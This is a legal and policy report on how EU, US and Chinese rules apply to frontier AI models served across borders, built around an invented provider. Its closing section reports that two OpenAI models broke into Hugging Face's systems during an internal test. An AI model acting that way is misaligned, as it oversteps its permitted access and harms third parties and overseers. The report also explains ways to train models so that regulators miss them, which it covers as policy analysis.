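# How far national AI rules reach: frontier models served in more than one country

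## How can one country's law apply to an AI model run from another?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Its provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and offers it to others under its own name. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which the provider obtains by training. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model in any country with a suitable data centre. An exchange with a chatbot may therefore involve a company in one country, a computer in a second and a user in a third, and all three governments may claim authority over it.

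A state's jurisdiction is its authority over people, property and conduct. When a state applies its own law to people or conduct outside its territory, lawyers call this extraterritorial jurisdiction, or extraterritorial reach. The practice is much older than AI, and most of the precedents come from criminal and commercial law. In a 2006 report, the United Nations International Law Commission attributed the growth of extraterritorial jurisdiction to multinational companies, global finance, cross-border crime and the internet, among other causes.

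Larkspur, an invented provider, has its headquarters in California, where it trains its models and where a Canadian engineer works on them. It rents servers in Ireland and Singapore, and its customers are in Germany, South Korea and Brazil.

### Three ways a model crosses a border

Larkspur can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. This is called API access because the customer's software sends requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Chatbot websites and phone apps work in much the same way. Because the customer never holds the weights, Larkspur can refuse an account, filter requests, keep logs, alter the model or switch it off. This control can be worldwide. In June 2026 the US developer Anthropic, under a government order to bar foreigners, withdrew two models from all users within hours (Rozenshtein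 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Larkspur can also place a copy of the weights on servers abroad, in this case in Ireland, for instance to add capacity or shorten delays. A complete copy of the model is then on machines that another company owns and that Irish authorities can physically reach. Larkspur can still close its German customers' accounts, and those customers may notice no difference. Larkspur gives up more control if it installs the model on a customer's machines. It then depends on its contract with the customer and any technical locks it has built in, and it may no longer see what people ask the model to do.

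When Larkspur releases a model as an open-weight download, anyone can copy the file. Larkspur chooses the release date and the licence terms but controls very little after that. A user in Brazil can run the model without an account, so Larkspur has no account to close. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" once a developer releases weights, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

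### Making rules, judging cases and enforcing the result

International law divides jurisdiction into three powers, and different limits apply to each. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, gives the standard definitions. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to apply that law in a particular case, usually through a court or tribunal. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance. Brazil would use all three powers if it passed a law on chatbots, a Brazilian court found that Larkspur had broken it, and Brazilian officials collected a fine.

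The usual starting point is the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French ship and a Turkish ship collided on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted a French national after the French ship reached Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. But the court found no general ban on a state dealing at home with acts that took place abroad. So Brazilian judges may hear a case about what Larkspur did in California, but Brazilian police may not search its offices there without US consent.

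A state may enforce a rule only if it had the right to make it, but it can have the right to make a rule that it cannot enforce. The United Nations report cites a German case on Holocaust denial online and a French case against Yahoo as examples of courts holding that a state may legislate and judge even where it cannot enforce. A country's law can therefore validly bind Larkspur even if the country has no practical way to make it pay. For this reason, lawyers who advise American companies on the EU's AI Act distinguish between whether the Act covers a US business and whether the EU can enforce it. Pregasen (2026) writes in *U.S. Companies Face EU AI Act's Possible August 2026 Compliance Deadline* that the EU's actual ability to enforce the Act "can heavily depend on the circumstances".

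### The grounds for regulating conduct abroad

A state that makes rules for conduct abroad needs some link to that conduct. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a 1987 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, lists the four grounds that matter most for AI:

- Territory. A state may regulate people, property and conduct within its borders, so Ireland can set fire-safety rules for a data centre in Dublin whoever owns it.
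- Effects. A state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home: German competition law, for example, covers agreements that restrict competition in Germany even if the companies made them elsewhere.
- Nationality. A state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so the United States can forbid a Californian company to sell to a particular country through a foreign office.
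- Protection of the state. A state may act against foreigners whose conduct abroad threatens its fundamental interests, for instance by counterfeiting its currency.

States accept some of these grounds more readily than others. Territory and nationality are well established. The effects ground has been more contentious, though it has slowly gained acceptance in competition law. The European Union criticised the United States for relying on it and later extended its own merger control to companies outside Europe. South Korea's competition authority acted against foreign manufacturers in 2002, and a statute that took effect in 2005 gave the practice a firmer legal basis. Other countries resist more strongly when a state uses the same reasoning to advance its foreign policy. They responded to the 1996 US sanctions laws on Cuba and Libya with diplomatic protests and laws designed to block them.

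The newer Restatement (Fourth), of 2018, bases all of these grounds on a single test, a "genuine connection" between the state and what it wants to regulate. Ryngaert regrets that the drafters did not define the term further, because some territorial links may be too weak to count. His example is a payment between foreigners whose only link to the United States is that the dollars clear through a US bank account. A request from a Brazilian user that happens to pass through Larkspur's servers in Singapore raises a similar doubt. Singapore plainly has authority over the servers, but it is much less clear whether that link also entitles it to regulate what the Brazilian may ask.

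Several states can satisfy the test at once, and international law has no settled way of ranking them. The 1987 Restatement treated as binding a rule that a state must weigh other states' interests and refrain from regulating where doing so would be unreasonable. The 2018 version reduces this to a principle that US courts may use when they interpret US statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few states have followed the older rule for it to count as customary law. In a 1988 case about wood pulp producers, the EU's Court of Justice declined to limit its jurisdiction on such grounds. But Ryngaert thinks broader principles, such as non-intervention and proportionality, still impose some restraint. Larkspur could raise those principles in court, although no rule settles which government it must obey.

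### Market-access rules and export controls

Governments have used these powers over AI models in two main ways. The first is a market-access rule, which applies because a provider offers a model in the regulating country or because the model has effects there. The leading example is the EU's AI Act, which covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the Act (2025), a provider can do this by offering the model through an API, a cloud service or a website chatbot, uploading it to a public repository, or putting a copy on a customer's own infrastructure. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

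A rule of this kind applies based on where the model's users are. Larkspur's position under the AI Act would not change if it moved every server out of Ireland but kept its German customers. If it had never offered the model in Europe, the EU would have no reason to regulate it based on the location of its headquarters.

Export controls start from the other end. They restrict what may leave a country and who may receive it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to civilian goods, software and technology, including those with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers everything in the United States and "all U.S. origin items wherever located". It also covers some foreign products that contain enough controlled American content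 or that derive from specified American technology. Three kinds of transfer matter for a model:

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, such as sending a file from California to Ireland.
- A re-export is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, such as sending the same file on from Ireland to Singapore.
- A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The regulations treat it as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident.

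Even when the regulations apply, Larkspur needs a licence only if another part of them requires one. This can depend on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Rozenshtein thinks these rules fit model weights more naturally than any other part of an AI service, because the weights are the technology itself. Using American software remotely from abroad has not traditionally counted as an export.

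An export control thus follows the technology. It still applies to a copy of the weights after the copy leaves the United States, however many German customers Larkspur has. Its legal basis is weakest once the copy is abroad. The nationality ground covers people, companies, ships and aircraft, but the United Nations report does not mention goods or files. When an Irish company passes an American file to a Singaporean one, the United States therefore has to rely on some other link, most plausibly the protection of its security. When the United States extended its export regulations during the Cold War to stop foreign sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, the European Community called the measures "unacceptable under international law".

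### Which states have a claim on Larkspur?

Each part of Larkspur's business gives at least one state a ground for making rules.

| Part of the business | Who can make rules | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in California | United States | Territory; nationality of the company |
| Canadian engineer in California | United States | Territory |
| | Canada | Nationality of the engineer |
| Servers in Ireland | Ireland and the EU | Territory |
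| | United States | Nationality of the company |
| Servers in Singapore | Singapore | Territory |
| | United States | Nationality of the company |
| Customers in Germany | Germany and the EU | Territory, for sales made there; effects |
| Customers in South Korea | South Korea | Territory, for sales made there; effects |
| Customers in Brazil | Brazil | Territory, for sales made there; effects |

The claims of these seven countries and the EU differ in strength. Canada's is the weakest in practice, because common-law countries, including Canada, have tended to apply their criminal law to citizens abroad only for very serious offences such as treason or murder. The engineer's nationality matters far more under US law. If she is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, showing controlled technology to her at her desk in California is a "deemed export" to Canada, even though nothing has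 crossed a border.

Ireland and Singapore have few or no Larkspur customers to protect, but they host the servers, so they can inspect a data centre or order its operator to disconnect a server without another state's permission. Brazil and South Korea have users whom the model may harm, which gives them a sound basis for making rules, but Larkspur has no staff, servers or offices in either country. The same is true of Germany, except that it shares EU law with Ireland, where some of the servers are.

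None of these claims cancels another. Under BIS regulations, a company that meets US requirements must still comply with foreign law, and complying with foreign law does not excuse breaking US rules.

If Larkspur posts its weights online for anyone to download, the model falls outside US export control as long as its licence doesn't restrict passing them on. The US regulations generally exclude software and technology that the public can obtain without such restrictions, and they name posting on a public website as one way to make it available. The same upload can bring the model under the EU's AI Act, because the European Commission treats making a model available for download on the EU market as placing it on that market.

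## When does a government treat a model as a strategic capability and not as a product?

Governments regulate medicines and cars as products. A company may sell them if it meets safety rules, and officials can fine it or order a recall if it does not. A government that treats an AI model this way lets the provider choose its customers, while one that treats the model as a strategic capability, as it would missile technology, decides who may have it and may also claim a right to use it. No statute states this distinction explicitly, but it shows in the tests that determine whether a rule covers a model, and even more in what officials can do once it does.

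### Thresholds in Europe, the United States and China

Most of the tests begin with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria such as its size, benchmark results and number of business users. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by a London law firm, adds that the Commission may change the threshold or introduce new benchmarks.

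American rules have used a training threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ FLOP. In January 2025 BIS issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which would generally have required a licence to export the weights of closed-weight models (those whose developers don't release the weights) at or above that level. BIS justified the rule on grounds of national security and foreign policy, according to a Chinese digest of the text, CCID's (赛迪智库) *人工智能扩散框架* (2025). The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to comply. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, uses the same threshold for a different purpose, to decide which developers must publish safety information.

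China's proposal is the broadest. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce, or MOFCOM (商务部, 2026), and the science ministry published a draft addition to China's list of technologies barred or restricted from export, with comments open until 15 November. Under the draft, a large model would need an export licence if it used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft item by item.

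| Rule | Test | Status | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | In force | Safety testing and reporting |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Closed weights and at least 10²⁶ FLOP | Abandoned in May 2025 | Export licence |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | In force | Disclosure |
| China's draft list | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank | Draft; exporters must already register | Export licence |

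### Two models, one amount of data

The standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters (the model's individual weights) × training tokens (the short pieces of text it learns from). For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Suppose Larkspur trains a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The model has 1 trillion parameters (10¹²) and learns from 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10¹³). Its estimated training compute is 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That exceeds every compute threshold, at twelve times the EU's and slightly above the American and Chinese ones.

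Larkspur then trains a second model on the same data with a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many specialised parts. This model has 2.5 trillion parameters in total but uses only 60 billion for any one token. Only the parameters in use count towards the compute estimate, which is 6 × 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹³, or 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second model is two and a half times as large as the first but took about a seventeenth of the compute, which puts it below both the EU's threshold and the 10²⁶ figure.

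A Chinese model with 2.5 trillion parameters, of which 60 billion are active, may need a Chinese export licence, depending on which number counts. Token Runner's account of the draft rule gives the limit as 2 trillion parameters and mentions no distinction between total and active ones. The total is above that limit, while the active parameters are only 3% of it. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, by the journalist Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), compares the limit with the headline figures for real models. It places Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 above the limit and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, below it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to AsiaOne's launch report, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). Developers of mixture-of-experts models normally advertise the total, so Rong's comparison implies that the total counts. That is also the more natural reading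 of an export rule, since the whole file would cross the border, but a developer near the limit would want China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) to confirm it.

The EU result for Larkspur could change. The second model would cross 10²⁵ FLOP if it were trained on 28 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. The AI Act also counts compute used after the main training run, for instance on fine-tuning, but the estimate leaves that out.

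### What compute misses

Lawmakers chose compute as a measure because it is convenient. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that officials can quantify and detect it, and that the chips come from a concentrated supply chain, which makes it possible to withhold them. A provider can also estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The measure works up to a point, because models have tended to improve predictably with more compute.

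Distillation weakens that link. A developer has a strong "teacher" model produce answers and then trains a smaller "student" on them, so the student acquires much of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. Larkspur could use its dense model to write 1 trillion tokens, then train a student with 50 billion parameters on those and 9 trillion ordinary ones. Training the student would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Writing the teacher's text would take about another 2 × 10²⁴, which the AI Act counts as synthetic data generation. The total would be about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher, here 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

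*Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four other ways around a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and letting a model use more compute to answer each question. The last is a problem for every law in the table, because a model that "thinks" for an hour can solve problems it can't solve in a minute, but its training compute is the same. *Beyond Training* still regards the thresholds as a useful first screen, because they pick out models that officials should examine more closely.

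*The Closing Window* (2026) names two conditions that a threshold needs even to work as a screen: advanced models must require large clusters of chips that the authorities monitor, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Distillation threatens the second condition. Distributed training, in which a developer spreads the work over many small clusters, threatens the first. It doesn't reduce the number of operations, so the developer would still exceed the legal threshold, but officials might never find out.

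Slaughter and May think the EU test could also be too broad. As ordinary models grow, so many may pass 10²⁵ FLOP that the Commission cannot supervise them properly. But the systemic-risk rules cover only general-purpose models. A specialised model that finds security flaws in critical software could fall outside them however much compute went into it.

Parameter count is a cruder measure than compute, as the two Larkspur models suggest. TMTPost's (钛媒体) *从数参数到算算力* presents the view of Tang Jie, a Chinese computer scientist, that the parameter count reflects how much knowledge a model stores, while FLOP determine its intelligence. If he is right, China's parameter test will catch some models that are large but not especially intelligent. Parameters are easier to check, though, because an official can count them in a file but has to rely on the developer's records for the compute.

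### Tests based on capability

Some governments have begun to ask directly what a model can do, above all in cyberattacks. In separate items, China's draft would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would restrict the export of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI's help, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang [谢 and 黄], 2026). In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models that focuses on their cyber abilities.

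The Chinese draft also puts numbers on the abilities of agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Rong lists the conditions, any one of which would be enough for a restriction:

- Planning: the agent breaks a task into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the breakdown and a 90% success rate on the steps.
- Coordination: at least 60 agents work together at once, within set limits on time and disagreement.
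- Tools: the agent can use at least 200 outside tools and picks the right one at least 90% of the time.

Another item covers rapid decision-making, and one of its conditions is scoring higher than 90% of humans on standard game benchmarks. Rong expects the item to affect the engines behind game-playing systems from companies such as Tencent and NetEase, but not the games they sell.

Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but they are harder to apply consistently because the results depend on the tools around the model and the skill of the person using it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence institute, gives an example from late 2025, based on Anthropic's own account. A Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own software to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A test of the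 model alone might not have shown that it could be used this way.

China's top-ten condition raises a different difficulty because it is relative. Ten models will always meet it, whether or not any of them is dangerous, and a model can drop out only because competitors release better ones. A model that its developer has never made public may have no ranking. Unlike a fixed FLOP threshold, however, the condition keeps up with progress. It seems better suited to protecting a technological lead than to preventing a particular kind of harm.

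### Documents and fines, or licences and secrecy

Once a model falls under the EU's systemic-risk rules, its provider must evaluate it, test it against attack, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and in serious cases can require it to withdraw the model. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Unless the Commission intervenes, the provider may sell the model to anyone.

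Under an export control, the provider must wait for permission, and officials may keep their reasons secret. RUSI's commentary compares how open the EU and US systems are. The EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, can demand documents and evaluate models under published articles of the AI Act. Executive Order 14409 gives the US government early access to models that meet a certain threshold, but the threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it fairly. RUSI accepts that governments may have good reason to examine a model, but objects to criteria that nobody outside government can see.

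The EU falls between the two approaches but is closer to product law. The AI Act regulates access to the EU market and adds a tier of rules for models whose effects could reach a whole society. It does not cover AI systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so decisions about AI as an instrument of state power stay largely with the member states. Germany could therefore buy an exclusively military system built on Larkspur's model without the Act applying to that system, and the Act would still protect the company's ordinary German customers.

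### Who decides how the Pentagon uses a model?

The US government has gone further and claimed a say over the terms on which it uses a model. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restriction and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from defence work. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the designation as a response to Anthropic's attempt to limit how customers use its technology. Around the same time, the government proposed contract terms that would let it freely use every AI tool it buys.

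The courts have reached different results. A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to a law firm's article, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Any provider that serves a model over an API has that ability, so the reasoning could also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

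In August, a federal court in California had ruled on a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The two rulings reached opposite results, but neither overturns the other because they concern separate designations under separate statutes. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

During these disputes, an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so the new term covers modest software as well as frontier models, and no model needs a licence because of it.

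### Is strategic classification justified?

The best argument for treating a model as a strategic capability is that some harm is irreversible. HSF Kramer mentions reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found ways into widely used IT systems that human researchers had overlooked for decades. A hostile group with that ability could do great damage before a product regulator had finished its investigation, and a fine would not bring back stolen or exported weights. A licence requirement lets officials stop a transfer before it happens. Officials may also know of threats they cannot describe in public, which would explain some of the secrecy.

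China's government makes a similar case. A MOFCOM spokesperson quoted by Xie and Huang said that tools for generating malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and would endanger everyone's security if non-state groups obtained them. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) add another motive, preventing the outflow of core technologies. This is a weaker reason for emergency powers, because a model can be valuable to a competitor without being dangerous to anyone. A government that mixes the two aims will find it hard to persuade other countries that its controls are about safety.

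RUSI's commentary makes the best case against treating models as strategic capabilities. It uses the term "securitisation", from security studies, to describe how officials present an issue as an existential threat and so move it out of ordinary politics. A small group in Washington then decides who may use the models, with little public debate. Allies can lose access overnight, which encourages them to build their own models or adopt Chinese ones with open weights. Without a common standard, each company must bargain with the government alone. RUSI also worries that attention to frontier models distracts from basic defences, such as proper authentication and protection against phishing.

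The case for restricting a capability depends largely on how long it stays scarce. RUSI reports that open-weight models have nearly caught up on some cyber benchmarks, although closed models keep an advantage in the most difficult kinds of exploitation. If an equivalent model will be free to download in a few months, a restriction can give defenders that time to repair their systems, but it cannot keep the capability from attackers for long. The harm to allied users and to trust in the provider may last longer. The case for control is therefore much stronger for a specific, rare ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, than for every model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It is stronger still if the government publishes its criteria and lets the provider contest the decision, neither of which requires revealing the details of an attack.

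## When does the EU AI Act apply to a provider outside the EU?

The EU's AI Act covers providers outside the EU that place an AI model or an AI system on the EU market. It can also cover a company that has never offered anything in Europe, if people there use what its AI system produces. This second rule applies only to systems, not models. A model is the trained network itself, while an AI system is a product built around one, such as a chatbot with its interface, instructions and filters. Most frontier companies provide both.

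### What Article 2 covers

The territorial rules are in *Article 2* of the European Union's AI Act. Its first paragraph lists who the Act covers:

- Point (a): providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market, or put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever the providers are.
- Point (b): deployers, meaning organisations and professionals that use AI systems, if they are in the EU.
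- Point (c): providers and deployers of AI systems that are outside the EU, where the output of the system "is used in the Union".
- Points (d) to (g): importers and distributors, manufacturers that sell an AI system together with their own product, EU representatives of foreign providers, and affected people in the EU.

The Act applies to foreign providers under points (a) and (c) of Article 2. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of either point.

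Point (c) does not mention general-purpose models, so a Californian developer does not take on the Act's duties for models just because a text written with its model turns up in Paris. Those duties include technical documentation, a copyright policy and, for models with systemic risk, safety testing. But if the developer also runs the chatbot that wrote the text, it may have duties as the chatbot's provider. Since 2 August 2026, providers of such systems have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI and mark generated content so that software can detect it. Providers of systems already on sale by then had until 2 December to add the marks. Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) of the Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, start on 2 December 2027.

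According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the Act covers a system if a company sells it in the EU or if using it affects people there. Article 2 is narrower than this loose description. If an American company used an AI system in Chicago to decide which foreign offices to close, the decision could affect people in Munich, but the company would be using the output in Chicago rather than in the EU.

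### Placing a model on the market

A provider places a model on the market when it makes the model available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, so a free chatbot counts as well as a paid API.

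The Commission counts almost every method of supply as placing a model on the EU market, including API access, cloud services, downloads, the provider's own chatbot, mobile apps, software libraries and physical copies. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, which every frontier model far exceeds.

Because only the first supply counts, it matters whether a new version is a new model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, and treats whatever the provider later develops from that run as the same model. A provider that fine-tunes its model every month is therefore updating a model already on the market, even if it gives each version a new name.

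### When another company brings the model to Europe

A model can also reach the EU market through a customer. Suppose Larkspur had no dealings in Europe but licensed its model to a South Korean company, which built it into a translation app and sold the app in France. The Commission would treat the model as on the EU market once the app went on sale there. Larkspur would be the model's provider, with all a provider's duties.

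Larkspur can avoid this by excluding the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover products that other companies build with the model as well as direct use of it. If the Korean company sold its app in France anyway, it would become the model's provider in Larkspur's place.

The Korean company would then have to document a model it did not train and publish a summary of training data it has never seen. Slaughter and May see "a degree of legal fiction" in a similar transfer of duties under the rules for high-risk systems, since many of those duties depend on knowledge or control that the new provider may lack. The Korean company would benefit from reading its licence before launching in Europe.

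The guidelines do not prescribe wording for excluding the EU. A licence term that names the EU seems the obvious minimum. But if Larkspur's engineers helped prepare the French launch, Larkspur would struggle to argue that it had unequivocally excluded the EU.

### Output that people use in the EU

The EU added the output ground to close a loophole. *Recital 22*, an introductory paragraph that explains the Act but is not binding by itself, gives the example of a company in the EU that hires a contractor abroad for work involving a high-risk AI system. The contractor processes data from the EU on a system it runs elsewhere and sends back the result.

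A German employer could, for example, send job applications to a contractor in India whose AI system ranks the candidates. Nobody has placed the system on the EU market, yet its rankings help decide who gets a job in Germany. Without point (c), the employer could avoid the rules for recruitment systems by moving the software abroad.

The wording of point (c) covers much more than that case. AI output is mostly text, images and code, which people copy and forward without asking the provider. Slaughter and May point out that a single item generated in the United States, India or China and then shared on social media in the EU could bring the original provider under the Act. The recital is narrower, referring to output that is "intended to be used in the Union", but Article 2 doesn't mention intention.

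The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) say that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not alone trigger" the duties of a foreign provider whose interactive or generative system is not on the EU market. This helps a small company whose users' pictures spread online, but the guidelines cover only the transparency duties and do not bind the courts. National authorities may also still treat the output itself as breaking the Act.

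It is also unclear how a provider can show that a use was unauthorised or unforeseeable. Slaughter and May note that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems casts doubt on whether terms of use alone are enough. A provider that bans European use in its terms but knows that a large customer makes advertisements for French television would have a weak case. The word "alone" leaves the Commission free to consider that knowledge.

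Foreign deployers face a stricter test than foreign providers. Under the same guidelines, the Act covers a deployer abroad that foresees use of the output in the EU, for example when it posts a deepfake on the open internet. The deployer falls outside the Act only if the content reaches the EU through channels it could not foresee or control. So a marketing agency in Brazil that posts a deepfake may have to label it under EU law, even if the company whose system made the video has no duties under the Act. A Brazilian who posts one purely for fun does not have to label it, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use.

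### A representative in the EU

Article 54 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative is a person or company that accepts a written mandate to act for the provider. According to *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, the representative must check the technical documentation, give the authorities information that shows compliance, and cooperate with them. The Act also requires the representative to end the mandate and inform the AI Office if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules.

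The representative does more than receive the provider's mail, and Slaughter and May warn that the role brings extra costs and questions of liability. A careful representative will want access to the provider's records and some protection if the provider misleads it. The arrangement gives the AI Office a contact under EU jurisdiction, although the model and the people who understand it may all be in California.

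Providers of free and open-source models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, a provider must publish the weights and basic information about the model, and license it so that anyone can use, change and pass it on. Licences that allow only research or require large companies to get separate permission do not qualify.

### Does EU copyright law follow the training?

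The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. EU law generally allows automated analysis of works that are lawfully accessible online, but rights holders can opt out of commercial uses. The policy must include ways to identify and respect those opt-outs. The provider must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Both duties apply to open-source models too.

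A country's copyright law normally applies only within its borders, so American law governs copying on a server in California. Under Recital 106 of the Act, however, providers should comply with EU copyright law wherever they train their models. According to William Fry, the aim is to prevent developers from gaining a competitive advantage in the European market by training under looser rules elsewhere.

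The EU can defend its requirement to respect European copyright opt-outs as a condition of sale. The requirement does not make copying in California a breach of European copyright, and a developer that stays out of Europe can ignore it. But a developer can meet the condition only by changing what it does in California, usually months before it has anything to sell, because it cannot easily remove a novel from a model already trained on it. A developer that might want European customers later therefore has to respect the opt-outs from the start.

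The legal basis is also less firm than the recital suggests. Recitals can help a court interpret an article, but they cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. The article requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, without stating that this law covers copying abroad. A provider could argue that its training in the United States broke no EU law and that its policy therefore need not cover that training. The Commission could reasonably reply that the duty would then mean little for the foreign companies that train most of the leading models. Slaughter and May list the extension of copyright law beyond Europe among the main controversies over the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

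### Models already on the market in August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. "Placing on the market" refers to the EU market, so the date of the European launch determines which deadline applies. A model that went on sale in the United States in 2024 but reached Europe only in October 2025 does not get the extra time.

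The later deadline covers an older model throughout its life. Because the Commission also defines a model broadly, a provider seems able to keep updating an early-2025 model without losing the extension. The extension would not cover a model produced by a new pre-training run.

Providers of the older models don't have to retrain them, make them "unlearn" material, or fill gaps in old records of training data if doing so is impossible or would be disproportionately costly. They must disclose any such gaps and justify them in the copyright policy and the training summary.

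### Models that stay inside the company

A provider may run its most capable model for months before offering it to anyone else. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also excludes models created and used solely for scientific research.

On the Commission's reading, a company that uses a model internally still places it on the market if the model is used for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If Larkspur used an unreleased model only to study how neural networks learn, the Act would not apply to the model. If Larkspur used the model to decide which German customers' accounts to suspend, the Act would probably apply, even though no customer could talk to the model.

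Many cases fall between these two. Suppose the unreleased model writes most of the code for Larkspur's commercial chatbot. Human programmers could do the same work more slowly, so Larkspur could argue that the model is useful but not essential. That argument weakens as Larkspur comes to depend on the model. The Commission's guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment and do not discuss this example.

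The AI Office can learn about a powerful model before its release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the large pre-training run begins, so the notice may be due before the model exists. From the notice, officials learn how much compute the provider plans to use, but not how the finished model will perform in tests.

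That gap became a public issue in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. According to Gao, he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

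Whether OpenAI had to report the incident to the AI Office is disputed. Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably did not, because the test was internal and one model was unreleased. On his reading, the exclusion for testing before release would apply, and the duty to report serious incidents concerns models on the market. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) likewise suggests that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames.

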